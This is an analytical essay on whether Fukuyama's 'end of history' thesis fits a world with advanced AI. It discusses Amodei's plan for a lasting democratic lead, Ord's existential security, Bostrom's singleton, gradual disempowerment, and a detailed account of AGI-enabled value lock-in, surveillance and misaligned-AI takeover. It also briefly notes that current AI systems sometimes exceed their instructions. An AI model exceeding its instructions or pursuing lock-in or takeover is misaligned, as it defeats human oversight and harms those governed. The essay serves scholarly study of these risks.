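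This is a large change from 2002, and his work on organisations helps explain it. Fukuyama has long argued that leaders should delegate more, because the people closest to a problem usually know most about it. A lieutenant attacking a village knows things that a general a hundred kilometres away does not. How much to delegate depends on ability, so the Federal Reserve can give its economists more discretion than an airport can give its security screeners. Applying this rule to machines would mean giving them more authority every time they improved. But the rule depends on the general being able to replace the lieutenant and on both fighting for the same side. People would have to establish that they could replace a machine and that it was on their side.

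Fukuyama does not expect AI to find a better political order by thinking about it. Walker asked him to imagine that OpenAI had secretly built a superintelligence and let him consult it. He doubted it would get the answer right, because political judgement depends on local knowledge. A policy that works in China may fail in India, or work in only a few Indian states. He also said that political systems develop by trial and error, and that people would refuse if the machine recommended giving power to smart machines.

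By his own account, people are likely to hand over power one decision at a time, without ever agreeing to a new system. He may be right that nobody could deduce a new order from first principles, but that does little to protect the old one.

In 2002 Fukuyama called for governments to regulate biotechnology by permitting uses that treat disease and restricting those that redesign people, under international rules if necessary. He exempted information technology, which he said did little social harm. He thought biotechnology needed different treatment because its benefits were obvious and its harms subtle, so people would not recoil from it as they had from nuclear weapons. AI now fits that description at least as well as biotechnology does.

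But Fukuyama had also described how military competition forces states to adopt new technology. A country that restricted AI or genetic enhancement on its own would have to worry about rivals that did not. Only an international authority could remove that worry, and in the 2006 afterword he doubted that states would create a strong one, asking, "To whom would the world agree to give such authority?" He expected governments to make do with a patchwork of institutions for particular problems, which would have to restrain the most powerful states without being able to compel them.

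## Do hopes for a lasting good order after advanced AI repeat Fukuyama's reasoning?

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks a coalition of democracies might use advanced AI to gain that sort of power over other states. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", which he described as "a world where democracies have the upper hand and Fukuyama's dreams are realized". The philosophers Toby Ord, Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill have described other conditions that humanity might reach and perhaps keep permanently.

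### How Amodei gets to an "eternal 1991"

Earlier in the same essay, Amodei had used Fukuyama as a warning. He wrote that people at the start of the twentieth century believed they had put war behind them, and that Fukuyama announced a final triumph of liberal democracy that "hasn't happened yet". Amodei saw "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace". He expected AI to improve health almost by its nature, but both sides in a conflict can use it, and better surveillance and propaganda would probably help autocrats more. He called the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

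He therefore needed a plan where Fukuyama had relied on a tendency. It goes like this:

1. Democracies gain a clear lead in what Amodei calls powerful AI, which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run in millions of copies. They do this by securing the supply of chips, building quickly and keeping chips from their adversaries.
2. They turn the lead into military superiority.
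3. They share the benefits of AI with countries that support the coalition.
4. As more countries join, the remaining autocracies become isolated, until giving up the contest suits them better than continuing it.
5. The democracies' advantage becomes durable.
6. Within each country, information that autocrats cannot block and improvements in health, education and income lead more people to want democracy.

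The last step of Amodei's plan closely resembles Fukuyama's 1992 theory. The rest of the plan has no counterpart in Fukuyama's work, and he has denied ever meaning to justify American dominance. The plan resembles the situation in 1991 mainly because the Soviet Union's dissolution that year left America without a military equal.

At the end of the essay, Amodei comes much closer to Fukuyama. He argues that simple intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy lead by small steps to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values, and that "at least as a statistical tendency, this is where humanity was already headed". So he thinks liberal democracy rests on the best principle and that societies tend to arrive at it. With the word "eternal", he also expresses a hope that they could never lose it, though Fukuyama generally denied that liberal democracy was permanent in this sense.

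Amodei's case for the principle is thinner than Fukuyama's. He starts with the claim that children should not die of preventable diseases, then moves on to equal treatment for everyone's children and consistent punishments for people who hurt others. A competent dictator could accept all of that. Only the intuition about autonomy supports free elections, and people disagree about how far autonomy should extend. Amodei also observes that many attempts to imagine a good world seem to reach roughly the same vision. But if most of the people imagining these worlds grew up in liberal societies or read the same books, their agreement is weak evidence.

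Amodei made a stronger claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a darker sequel published in January 2026. He wrote that, just as feudalism became unworkable with the industrial revolution, AI might show that democracy is "the only viable form of government if humanity is to have a good future". The comparison with feudalism does not support this. Feudal rulers had to change because industrial states could outproduce and outfight them. But Amodei fears that advanced AI would make autocracies work better than they do today, since they would no longer depend on soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order. The condition "if humanity is to have a good future" also makes his claim a moral judgement, though it sounds like a prediction.

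### Safety first, and the best society later

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argued that humanity should first reach existential security, a condition in which the total remaining risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. People could then take as long as they needed to work out what kind of future would be best, a period he calls the long reflection, before trying to bring that future about. Ord did not himself try to say what the best society is.

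Existential security is hard to achieve because even a small constant risk adds up. Ord guessed that humanity's chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is about one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be (5/6)^10, or about 16 per cent, and it would keep falling towards zero. But if the risk halved every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 70 per cent. So a civilisation that is never perfectly safe can still have a good chance of lasting indefinitely if its risk keeps falling like this.

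Ord's permanent catastrophes include both extinction and a world stuck forever in a bad social order, even if its inhabitants want that order because they are mistaken about what is good. By this standard, someone who chose the wrong order and made it permanent would have caused the kind of disaster Ord hopes to prevent.

Bostrom's "singleton" is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can stop any threat to its supremacy. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), he wrote that it could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. He expects that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, partly because people have organised themselves on an ever larger scale, from bands to states to international bodies. A singleton could prevent wars and arms races, but if it became cruel or incompetent, no independent society would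 be left to do better.

MacAskill's word "viatopia" combines the Latin for "road" with the ending of "utopia". It means an intermediate state of society from which people could find their way to a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. The risk of catastrophe would be low, many possible futures would still be open, and people with different moral views could argue and experiment.

| Claim | What would be final | How it would come about | What it shares with Fukuyama | Where it differs |
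|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's "eternal 1991" | The advantage of democracies over autocracies | A lead in AI, military superiority and shared benefits | Liberal democracy rests on the best principle; prosperity helps it spread | It needs a deliberate plan backed by force, and the order might never be lost |
| Ord's existential security | A low total risk of permanent catastrophe | Institutions and technology that keep reducing the risk | Almost nothing | It leaves open which society is best |
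| Ord's long reflection | Nothing at first; later, perhaps whatever people conclude is best | A long inquiry under safe conditions | The question of the best society may have an answer | Nobody knows the answer yet |
| Bostrom's singleton | A single highest authority | Political organisation on an ever larger scale, helped by technology | History has a direction | The authority may be undemocratic, and may be good or bad |
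| MacAskill's viatopia | Nothing, except perhaps the rules that keep debate open | Low risk, many open futures and wide experiment | Free debate helps people find better ways to live | People are supposed to move on from it |

### What Fukuyama's case can and cannot test

Fukuyama's experience is mainly relevant to claims to know the best form of society. He observed that liberal democracy had no serious rival left and concluded that none was likely to arise. Amodei's closing pages depend on a similar inference. Ord and MacAskill avoid it by leaving open which form of society is best, and Bostrom's prediction of a singleton does not require the singleton to be good.

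To judge Ord's hope that humanity can secure its survival, we would want to know whether governments can detect an engineered disease early enough to contain it, or keep control of the machines they build. Fukuyama's mistakes about China are almost no help in answering either question.

In practice, though, safety may require a particular kind of government. Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that a future invention might let small groups easily destroy civilisation, and that only extremely effective policing and much stronger global governance could then prevent it. Those institutions would have to last as long as the danger did, so people who set out only to survive might also end up choosing a permanent political order.

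The economist Robin Hanson made a similar objection to the long reflection in 2021. During the reflection, someone would have to stop impatient groups from acting on their own conclusions, for example by settling other planets. Hanson thought only a powerful world government could do that, and that it might never give up its power. Ord could reply that the reflection need only stop choices that nobody could later reverse, not ordinary change. But someone would still need the power to decide which choices those were and to forbid them.

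In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill acknowledged a problem of this kind. He called it the lock-in paradox, because a society may need to lock in some institutions to prevent anyone from locking in its values. His suggestions for keeping moral progress going include free speech and fairly free migration. He argued that migration would help because where people choose to live is some evidence of which societies are better. Fukuyama used the same evidence to argue for liberal democracy.

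So even a deliberately unfinished society may need lasting liberal rules. Fukuyama could fairly see this as a version of his own thesis. This version is easier to defend than the original because it requires only that liberal institutions are the best ones for finding out how to live, which could be true even if people use them to discover something better than liberal democracy.

The Bulgarian philosopher Alexander Kanev (2025), in *Liberalism in the Age of AI*, defends liberalism partly for this reason. He compares liberalism to science because free debate lets people notice and correct their mistakes. But he warns that trial and error is less promising when a single error with AI or biotechnology could be disastrous, and that the margin for political experiments is shrinking. This warning is a good argument for Ord's order of priorities. It is harder to reconcile with an experimental society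 such as MacAskill's, which would have to allow many experiments while preventing the few that could make further experiments impossible.

### Would the democracies' lead last?

Amodei's version is the most specific, so it is the easiest to test. It can produce a lasting liberal order only if the coalition keeps its lead, its leading members stay liberal, and other countries eventually accept the arrangement.

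Amodei expects the lead to last mainly because AI can help build better AI. In his 2026 essay, he wrote that this was already speeding up work at Anthropic. Whoever was ahead might therefore move further ahead and become very hard to catch. But this feedback alone does not guarantee a growing lead. Suppose two countries each double their AI capability every year, and one started two years earlier. The leader will always be four times as capable and two years ahead. It would pull away only if being ahead made it improve faster and its rival could not copy what it had learned.

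The best AI models have been fairly easy to copy so far. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, a January 2025 response to Amodei, points out that friends and enemies have often reproduced them quickly. That same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as leading American ones at a much lower cost. Spies could also steal a model, since it is only a large collection of numbers. Amodei thinks that restrictions on chip sales can delay China by a few years at most, after which it will make its own chips.

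The United States had a lead of about that length in nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949. It ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that its spies had helped it build. America did not turn its four-year lead into lasting control, and it is not clear that it could have without another war. Amodei could reply that a few years of advanced AI might achieve far more than a few years with a small stock of atomic bombs. That may be right, but then his "eternal" order depends on what happens in those few years.

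### Would the leading democracies stay liberal?

The United States leads in AI and would presumably lead the coalition, yet both of the main indices show its democracy weakening.

Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party among the actors who might use AI to seize power. A democratic government that wanted to turn its army on its own people would now need thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate. With autonomous weapons, it might need only a handful. Amodei wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and would like new laws, perhaps even a constitutional amendment, to protect civil liberties.

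These are sensible limits, but his strategy would make them harder to keep. A coalition that wants military superiority through AI has to bring its AI companies and armed forces close together. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects the boundary between the state and the AI industry to disappear in such a race, as governments exempt the companies from ordinary rules and protect their secrets. The government would then have great power over its citizens, and fewer outsiders could see how it used that power.

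A permanent lead would also make failure worse. When Germany became a dictatorship in 1933, other powerful countries remained democratic and eventually defeated it. If the leader of an unbeatable coalition became a dictatorship, there would be no stronger democracy to oppose it.

### Would other countries join willingly?

The European Union provides the best evidence that hopes for a lasting good order after advanced AI might repeat Fukuyama's reasoning, because it shows that a government persuaded by shared benefits to adopt liberal institutions may not keep them. After 1989, countries in Central and Eastern Europe reformed their courts, protected minorities and held fair elections partly because they wanted to join, and nobody threatened to invade them if they refused. But Hungary, which joined in 2004, began dismantling its liberal institutions in 2010, when the Union could no longer withhold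 membership.

Amodei compares his offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to help other countries use nuclear energy for civilian purposes. The programme helped create the international inspection system that still exists, but it also spread nuclear knowledge and equipment. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. A coalition could share AI-designed medicines without much risk, but sharing the AI itself might give away part of its lead.

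China is the hardest case. Arena Magazine asks how China would react to an open plan for lasting American dominance, and whether carrying out the plan could start a war. A government that expects to be powerless in five years has a reason to fight while it still can. Amodei wants to offer such a government benefits for giving up, but that government would have to trust a coalition it could no longer resist.

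Even if every country accepted, the result would not be quite what Fukuyama had in mind. A government that adopts democracy because it has already lost the contest has not shown that it regards democracy as legitimate. Its acceptance is like the recognition Hegel's slave gave, which was worth little to the master. Its citizens might later come to see democracy as legitimate, as most Germans and Japanese did after 1945, but Germany and Japan had also seen their old systems end in disaster.

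### The best defence of Amodei's plan

Amodei can answer much of this by arguing that if one side is going to lead in AI, a democratic lead is safer than an autocratic one, even if it is dangerous and does not last. He wrote that even a temporary advantage would be useful, and described the "eternal 1991" only as an optimistic possibility. In the later essay, he proposed using part of the lead for safety, because democracies that were a few years ahead would have time to build powerful AI more carefully.

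Amodei's plan also fits some of the evidence better than Fukuyama's theory does. If Azar Gat and Carles Boix are right that democracy's success has owed a good deal to American strength, democracies cannot rely on the appeal of their principles. Amodei wants them to deliberately secure the advantage in strength that Gat thought they had gained by luck.

This is a good argument for wanting democracies to lead, but not for expecting their lead to be permanent. It also assumes somebody has to win. If the main powers could agree to limit the most dangerous uses of AI, a balance between them might be safer than a race. Amodei doubts that anyone could enforce such an agreement, and fears a balance would leave autocrats free to repress their own people, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

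Some critics object to Amodei's motives instead. The Decoder reported in 2026 that some accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. A commercial interest is a good reason for people outside the industry to check an argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Amodei says something similar, and lists AI companies among the actors the public should watch.

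### What if states no longer need their citizens?

The last step of Amodei's plan relies on economic growth to make people want democracy, as Fukuyama's theory did. But the middle class that growth creates has influence partly because the economy cannot run without them. AI might produce the same growth while making the economy less dependent on the middle class.

Carvalho describes how this could happen. Employers have always needed workers, and workers could strike. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites extended the vote and gave up some of their wealth partly to avoid unrest that would have stopped production. They also benefited from public schools and hospitals, because educated, healthy people made better workers. If machines did nearly all the work, a strike would threaten nobody, and the wealthy would have less reason to pay for other people's education.

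Governments also depend on people's earnings. In the mostly rich countries of the OECD, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue. If AI drove down wages and employment, much of that money would disappear just as more people needed help. The government would have to replace it by taxing the companies that owned the machines, which could demand influence in return. Taxing the owners might also become difficult. Carvalho imagines a rich family whose factory stops making cars for sale and starts making robots that grow the family's food and run its household. The family no longer sells goods or pays wages, so the government has no transactions to tax.

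Military service has given ordinary people some power too. Before 1918 about two-fifths of British men could not vote. Parliament gave the vote to nearly all of them that year, partly because denying it to men who had fought in the war seemed indefensible. A government that fought with drones instead of citizens would have less reason to share power with them.

In one part of Fukuyama's theory, military competition leads states to educate their people. If machines did the fighting and the inventing, the same competition would reward states for spending on chips and power stations instead of schools.

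Jan Kulveit and colleagues broaden the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They say that people could lose influence over society's main systems without a sudden leap in AI or openly hostile machines. Existing trends and incentives might be enough. Each company or government would replace people where machines did the job better, and no one would have to intend the overall result. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe.

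Amodei accepts the central point, writing that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if that need disappears. He therefore thinks AI could remove one of the supports of the "eternal 1991" he hoped it would bring about.

The other force in Fukuyama's account, the wish for recognition, would not replace that support. It leads people to want equal rights, but rulers grant those rights partly because the people have bargaining power. People who lost their jobs to machines might want recognition more than ever and have less power to get it.

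### Would citizens really lose their power?

Oil states are the closest example of governments that can do without their citizens' taxes. Saudi Arabia and Qatar are rich and undemocratic, and the political scientist Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil exporters tend to be less democratic than other countries at similar incomes. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011, after following individual countries over long periods and finding no sign that growing dependence on oil or minerals made those countries less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took over the profits that foreign companies had controlled.

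If Ross and Andersen are right, it matters a great deal who receives the money. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969. It has since put much of the revenue into a public fund, and it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. That suggests a democracy can survive a large income that does not depend on its citizens' work if its institutions are already strong. But most Norwegian adults still have jobs and pay taxes, so Norway's example doesn't show what would happen if the state did not need their work or taxes.

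Citizens have also gained power for other reasons. India's 1950 constitution gave every adult the vote, when most of its people were poor farmers who could not read, because the leaders of its independence movement believed in universal suffrage. Rival elites can also compete for popular support, as in 1867, when the British Conservatives gave many urban workers the vote partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. Retired people do little paid work, but rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote in large numbers.

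These examples show that economic usefulness is not the only source of political power, but not that the other sources would be enough without it. Pensioners can rely on their votes because elections still decide who governs, and India's leaders needed millions of people to help govern and defend a new country. Carvalho makes this point about universal basic income. People often assume that governments would share the wealth created by AI, but that depends on democratic institutions surviving while the wealth becomes concentrated.

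Economists might reply that people will always have some work, because even if machines are better at everything, it can be efficient to leave people the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest. Amodei answers that if machines were thousands of times more productive, the cost of dealing with people could exceed the value of their work, and even if people kept working, their wages might be very low. Workers who earned almost nothing would also have little power to strike.

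Cheap AI might help more, because if small organisations and individuals could run the most capable systems themselves, no company could punish a country or a business by cutting it off. Carvalho thinks this would reduce the danger of a few firms controlling the world economy. But he does not think it would solve the deeper problem, because it would not restore the need for workers.

Kanev is more hopeful, because AI could help people understand complicated issues and judge their governments. Informed citizens may be harder to deceive. But they could understand what a government is doing and still be unable to stop it, and Kanev also fears that people might lose control over an elite with much greater abilities.

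Nobody has observed a modern society that did not need most of its people, so this is still theory. Carvalho calls his exercise speculative and says he is exploring a tail risk, an unlikely but terrible outcome. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped at systems that still needed human help, workers would keep much of their bargaining power.

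The oil evidence suggests that whether democratic institutions come before the wealth may matter most. Norway had such institutions before it had oil money, so its voters could decide how to use the money. Citizens who wanted a share in the machines, or legal limits on how governments could use them, would likewise do best to secure these while employers still needed workers and the state still needed workers' taxes.

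## Could AI remove the causes that have ended earlier orders?

A government that did not need its people's work, taxes or military service might stay in power even if they wanted it gone. This is the best reason to think that Fukuyama's experience is a poor guide to what could follow advanced AI.

Fukuyama expected liberal democracy to last because people who lived under it would have no reason to want anything else. Much of the evidence against him, such as Hungary's years under Orbán, challenges that expectation. Such evidence would not count against an order that lasted because nobody could change it, since that order would survive even if all its citizens were bored, resentful or poor.

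A political order's survival is some evidence that it suits people if they are free to abandon it, but otherwise it shows only that the enforcement works. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and hardly anyone outside the country takes that as an argument for its system.

Democracies have also tried to make themselves permanent. Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. But the ban works only while German judges, police officers and soldiers are willing to uphold it. Every regime so far has depended on people in this way, and AGI might end that dependence.

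### Building an order that cannot change

The fullest case for this is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They assume that AGI exists, and take it to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They argue that it would then be technically possible to build an institution that pursued almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. The founders would have to do three things:

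1. Record their values in enough detail that nobody has to guess what they meant.
2. Build AI systems that carry out those values and do not drift away from them.
3. Give the institution enough power that nobody can disrupt it.

Writing already lets people pass on their values, but a text covers only the questions its author thought of. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that a new technology has created. With AGI, the founders could leave behind a whole mind, such as a digital copy of a human brain, if that proves possible, or an AI that had questioned them at length about hard cases. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which restates the argument, compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the American constitution means.

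The record could last because computers can detect and repair small errors. Suppose, for illustration, that each bit in a memory flips by accident once in 180 million years on average. A petabyte, which is 8 million billion bits, would then pick up about 120,000 errors a day. If the institution keeps five copies of every bit and resets all five to the majority value once a day, it loses a bit only when at least three of the copies flip on the same day. If errors are independent, the chance of losing even one bit of the petabyte this way in a billion years is about one in 10,000. Storing the whole record in several places would protect it from earthquakes and fires.

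Carrying out the values is harder. People who work for an institution always have goals of their own, such as staying alive or gaining status, but designers might be able to build an AI that pursued only the institution's goals. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of it. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to control anything much smarter than people. An institution without rivals could also use slow and inefficient methods to check its AI systems. And the AI's values would not have to match the founders' exactly, since the founders might prefer a single, slightly imperfect handover to AI over an endless series of handovers between human generations.

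Even a loyal AI would have to keep learning about the world, and learning might change its values, as experience changes people's. The institution could therefore frequently reset its AI systems to a tested state and have less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones. Before an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, explain the situation to each in a different order, and let them discuss it and vote. If a line of argument regularly changed the copies' minds, the institution could forbid it. At the extreme, it could halt all philosophy or all technological progress.

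To fend off opponents, the institution would need enough economic and military power that no one could challenge it. It would also have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival of similar strength, whether on Earth or after escaping into space. That might require close surveillance. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour. At that price, assigning one AI to watch each of 8 billion people day and night would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or about seven times the world's economic output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At those rates, it would fall a hundredfold in 8 to 26 years, bringing the bill down to about 7 per cent of the world's 2022 output. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be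 enough.

They are more confident about preserving the record and defeating opponents than about preventing drift, because they cannot show that they have ruled out every source of it. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, barring an encounter with aliens. They are most confident that a society could remain stable for a few million years on Earth, since it could stagnate if it were willing to give up growth and discovery. They discuss what people could do with AGI but say little about whether anyone would do it.

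### Four ways in which regimes have ended

*AGI and Lock-in* lists the main reasons why governments have failed to last and argues that AGI could remove each of them.

The first cause is foreign intervention. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, and Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreigners can also undermine a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they could see that people in freer societies were richer and happier. Fukuyama similarly argued that communist leaders gave up on planning because they had changed their minds.

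An institution that governed the whole world would have no foreigners to invade it and no better-run neighbour for its citizens to compare it with. MacAskill thinks several powers could also last side by side if defence became permanently much easier than attack, as it might be between distant star systems. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until somebody invented a way round them. Even if a future defence lasted, the citizens of each power might still see how the others lived, so the kind of pressure Caplan describes could remain.

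Rulers also grow old and die. In the fourteenth century BC the pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, the sun disc, and put up monuments meant to stand forever. After his death, the Egyptians gradually returned to their old gods and pulled down many of the monuments. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer in the 1950s, or train an AI to imitate him closely, and had then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. No successor could have denounced him. But this assumes that the copies would get along, and Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a human brain might come into conflict because each would want its own happiness. Each copy of Stalin would presumably want to be in charge, so the regime would be safer with an AI designed to serve it.

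New technology and new ideas have brought down other regimes by shifting power to people who did not have it. A dominant institution with plenty of loyal AI could adopt any useful invention itself. Invention might also end, since MacAskill describes a point of "technological maturity" at which people have discovered essentially everything there is to discover. Fukuyama told Walker that history cannot end unless technological development does. Believers in lock-in can agree and reply that technological development will one day end. Popper's argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge would then no longer apply.

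Until then, new technology could still force some institutions to give up one of their aims. Finnveden and colleagues consider an institution that wants to stay in power, do what its people want, and leave their beliefs alone. If an invention led the people to want a different system, the institution could not do all three. A liberal democracy is in nearly the same position, because it has to let its citizens make up their own minds and then do what they decide. A dictatorship can drop the last two aims and still be a dictatorship. AGI would therefore make a dictatorship easier to lock in than liberal democracy, the order Fukuyama thought final.

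The remaining cause is rebellion. Some rebels succeed because the regime's own supporters join them or stand aside. In October 1989, East German security forces let about 70,000 people march through Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Loyal AI soldiers and police would not stand aside. Other rebels defeat a regime whose supporters stay loyal, but they would have no hope if AI gave the regime a large enough advantage in power. This reasoning assumes that nobody can turn the machines against their owners. Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty here is cybersecurity, since one successful attack on a very centralised system might do damage worldwide.

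Rebellion might not occur to people. MacAskill expects that if rulers can choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps of human children too, the subjects of a future dictatorship will sincerely approve of it. Everyone would then want the order only because someone had designed them to.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue by elimination, much as Fukuyama did with liberalism's rivals in 1989. They go through causes of instability and conclude that AGI could remove each one, though they say their list is not meant to be complete. Their argument is still better protected against surprises than his was, because an institution with millions of capable AI systems could study a new threat and respond to it, which a principle of government cannot do. This would help only against threats the institution could recognise.

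### Why MacAskill avoids the term "lock-in"

MacAskill accepts most of this argument but prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" because "lock-in" suggests to him a state that society cannot leave. In the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change society whenever they liked but never choose to.

He also doesn't think lock-in can be defined as a state that will very probably persist. A society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust never stays in one state, yet its future is largely settled. Fukuyama's recent idea of a cycle between liberal and illiberal government would be another example. An event can also matter permanently without keeping anything fixed. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after someone built superintelligence, its government might later change beyond recognition, but the long-run future could still be much better or worse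 than if the other country had dominated.

*AGI and Lock-in* avoids some of these problems by defining a feature of the future as locked in once far fewer outcomes remain likely than before. MacAskill considers this the best definition so far, but he points out that it makes lock-in a large amount of path-dependence, with no clear line between the two. He therefore looks for effects that might easily not have happened, will last for a good part of civilisation's life, and make the future predictably better or worse.

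His version complicates the contrast between orders that people want and orders that rulers enforce. An order might last because the few people with the power to change it always happen to like it. To them it would seem to last because people want it, as in Fukuyama's account, while everyone else would experience it as enforced.

MacAskill uses a roulette wheel to answer the objection historians might raise that nothing in politics has ever settled down. The wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always ends up in one slot. This shows that long disorder can end, but not that political disorder will. We expect the ball to settle because we have seen it happen many times, and nobody has seen a civilisation settle. MacAskill does not claim to be certain. He estimates that events this century will settle about a third of what is now uncertain about how good the long-run future will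 be, and that most of that third will come from something other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

### What "for ever" requires

To last for ever, an order has to reduce its hazard rate, the chance of a breakdown in each period, in a particular way. If the hazard in century *t* is *h*ₜ, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is

(1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ).

If a political order has a constant 1 per cent risk of ending each century, its chance of surviving 100 centuries is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. That chance keeps falling towards zero, as it would with any constant risk, however small. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every century, the chance of surviving forever is about 98 per cent.

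If every hazard is below one, an order has some chance of lasting for ever when the sum of all its future hazards is finite, and no chance when the sum is infinite. The infinite case follows because 1 − *h* is never greater than e^(−*h*). The chance of surviving is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards, which shrinks to zero as the sum grows without limit. The finite case follows because the chance of a breakdown can never exceed the sum of the hazards. If that sum is finite, the hazards remaining after some century add up to less than one, so an order that reaches that century might survive all of them. It has some chance of reaching it, since no earlier hazard makes a breakdown certain. In the halving example the hazards add up to 2 per cent, so the chance of survival is at least 98 per cent.

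| Hazard per century | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | A million years | A trillion years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0 |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 95% | 91% | 79% | 0 |
| Halves from 1% but never falls below one in a million | 98% | 97% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| Halves from 1% without limit | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

A steadily falling risk of collapse is not enough to make an order permanent. If the risk falls in proportion to the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, its sum grows without limit, so the order is certain to end eventually. It would still have a 79 per cent chance of outlasting the Sun many times over, which might satisfy its founders. A constant risk matters more over longer periods. A risk of one in a million per century adds about 1 percentage point to the chance of collapse over a million years, but makes collapse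 practically certain over a trillion.

MacAskill describes how rulers might gradually reduce their risk of losing power, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A new world government might at first be able to make itself secure for only 10 years. It could use those years to become secure for another 20, and use the 20 to become secure for another 40. At the start, the rulers would need only enough technology to reach the next stage. Finnveden and colleagues add that the rulers could first stabilise society in a general way, then decide over the following centuries which values to lock in.

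Seventeen of these stages would cover more than a million years. If each stage carries a 5 per cent chance of failure, the government has about a 42 per cent chance of surviving all seventeen. If each carries a 1 per cent chance, it has about an 84 per cent chance. Because each stage is twice as long as the last, a constant chance of failure per stage means that the yearly hazard falls roughly in inverse proportion to the government's age, as in the series 1, 1/2, 1/3. Even so, the government will eventually fail. To have any chance of lasting forever, the rulers would have to make each stage safer than the one before, quickly enough for the remaining risks to have a finite sum.

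### Would the machines stay loyal?

Nobody in 2026 can build AI systems that meet these requirements. Developers still report that their most capable systems sometimes do more than their instructions allow.

Today's failures are only weak evidence about what a dominant institution could do later. Companies now build AI systems quickly and under competition, while an institution without rivals could spend a century testing a single design. Perfect behaviour in 2026 would be equally weak evidence that AI could preserve an order, because nobody has yet left an AI in charge of an army for a year, let alone a thousand. Present failures matter more for the early stages of a lock-in, since anyone who tried to start one soon would have to rely on systems much like today's.

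Failing to solve the alignment problem would not necessarily keep the future open. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if people keep building more powerful AI without solving it, the most likely result is a world controlled by misaligned AI, not a return to ordinary politics. People could not change that order either, although nobody would have chosen it.

### When every reasoner makes the same mistake

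AI systems could remain loyal to an institution's values and still misjudge what satisfies them. Suppose an institution has locked in the goal of creating as much happiness as possible, and one of its AI systems argues that a new kind of artificial mind would be twice as happy for the same amount of energy. In fact, these minds would feel nothing, but every AI in the institution shares the weakness in reasoning that led to the mistake, so they all check the argument and approve it. The institution then replaces its happy minds with ones that feel nothing, even though its stored values are exactly as the founders recorded them.

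A majority vote corrects mistakes only when the voters make different ones, and copies of a single mind are about as far from independent as voters can be. If 25 judges each err independently in one case out of ten, the majority will be wrong in only about one case in six million. But if 1 per cent of cases exploit a weakness that all the judges share, the majority will be wrong at least 1 per cent of the time, even with a million judges.

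The precautions in *AGI and Lock-in* deal with part of this problem. Giving fresh copies the evidence in different orders would expose arguments that persuade only in one order. Less experienced supervisors might notice that a colleague had come to want something the founders would have rejected. But a fresh copy has the original mind's weaknesses, and so does any AI the institution trains to filter out dangerous arguments.

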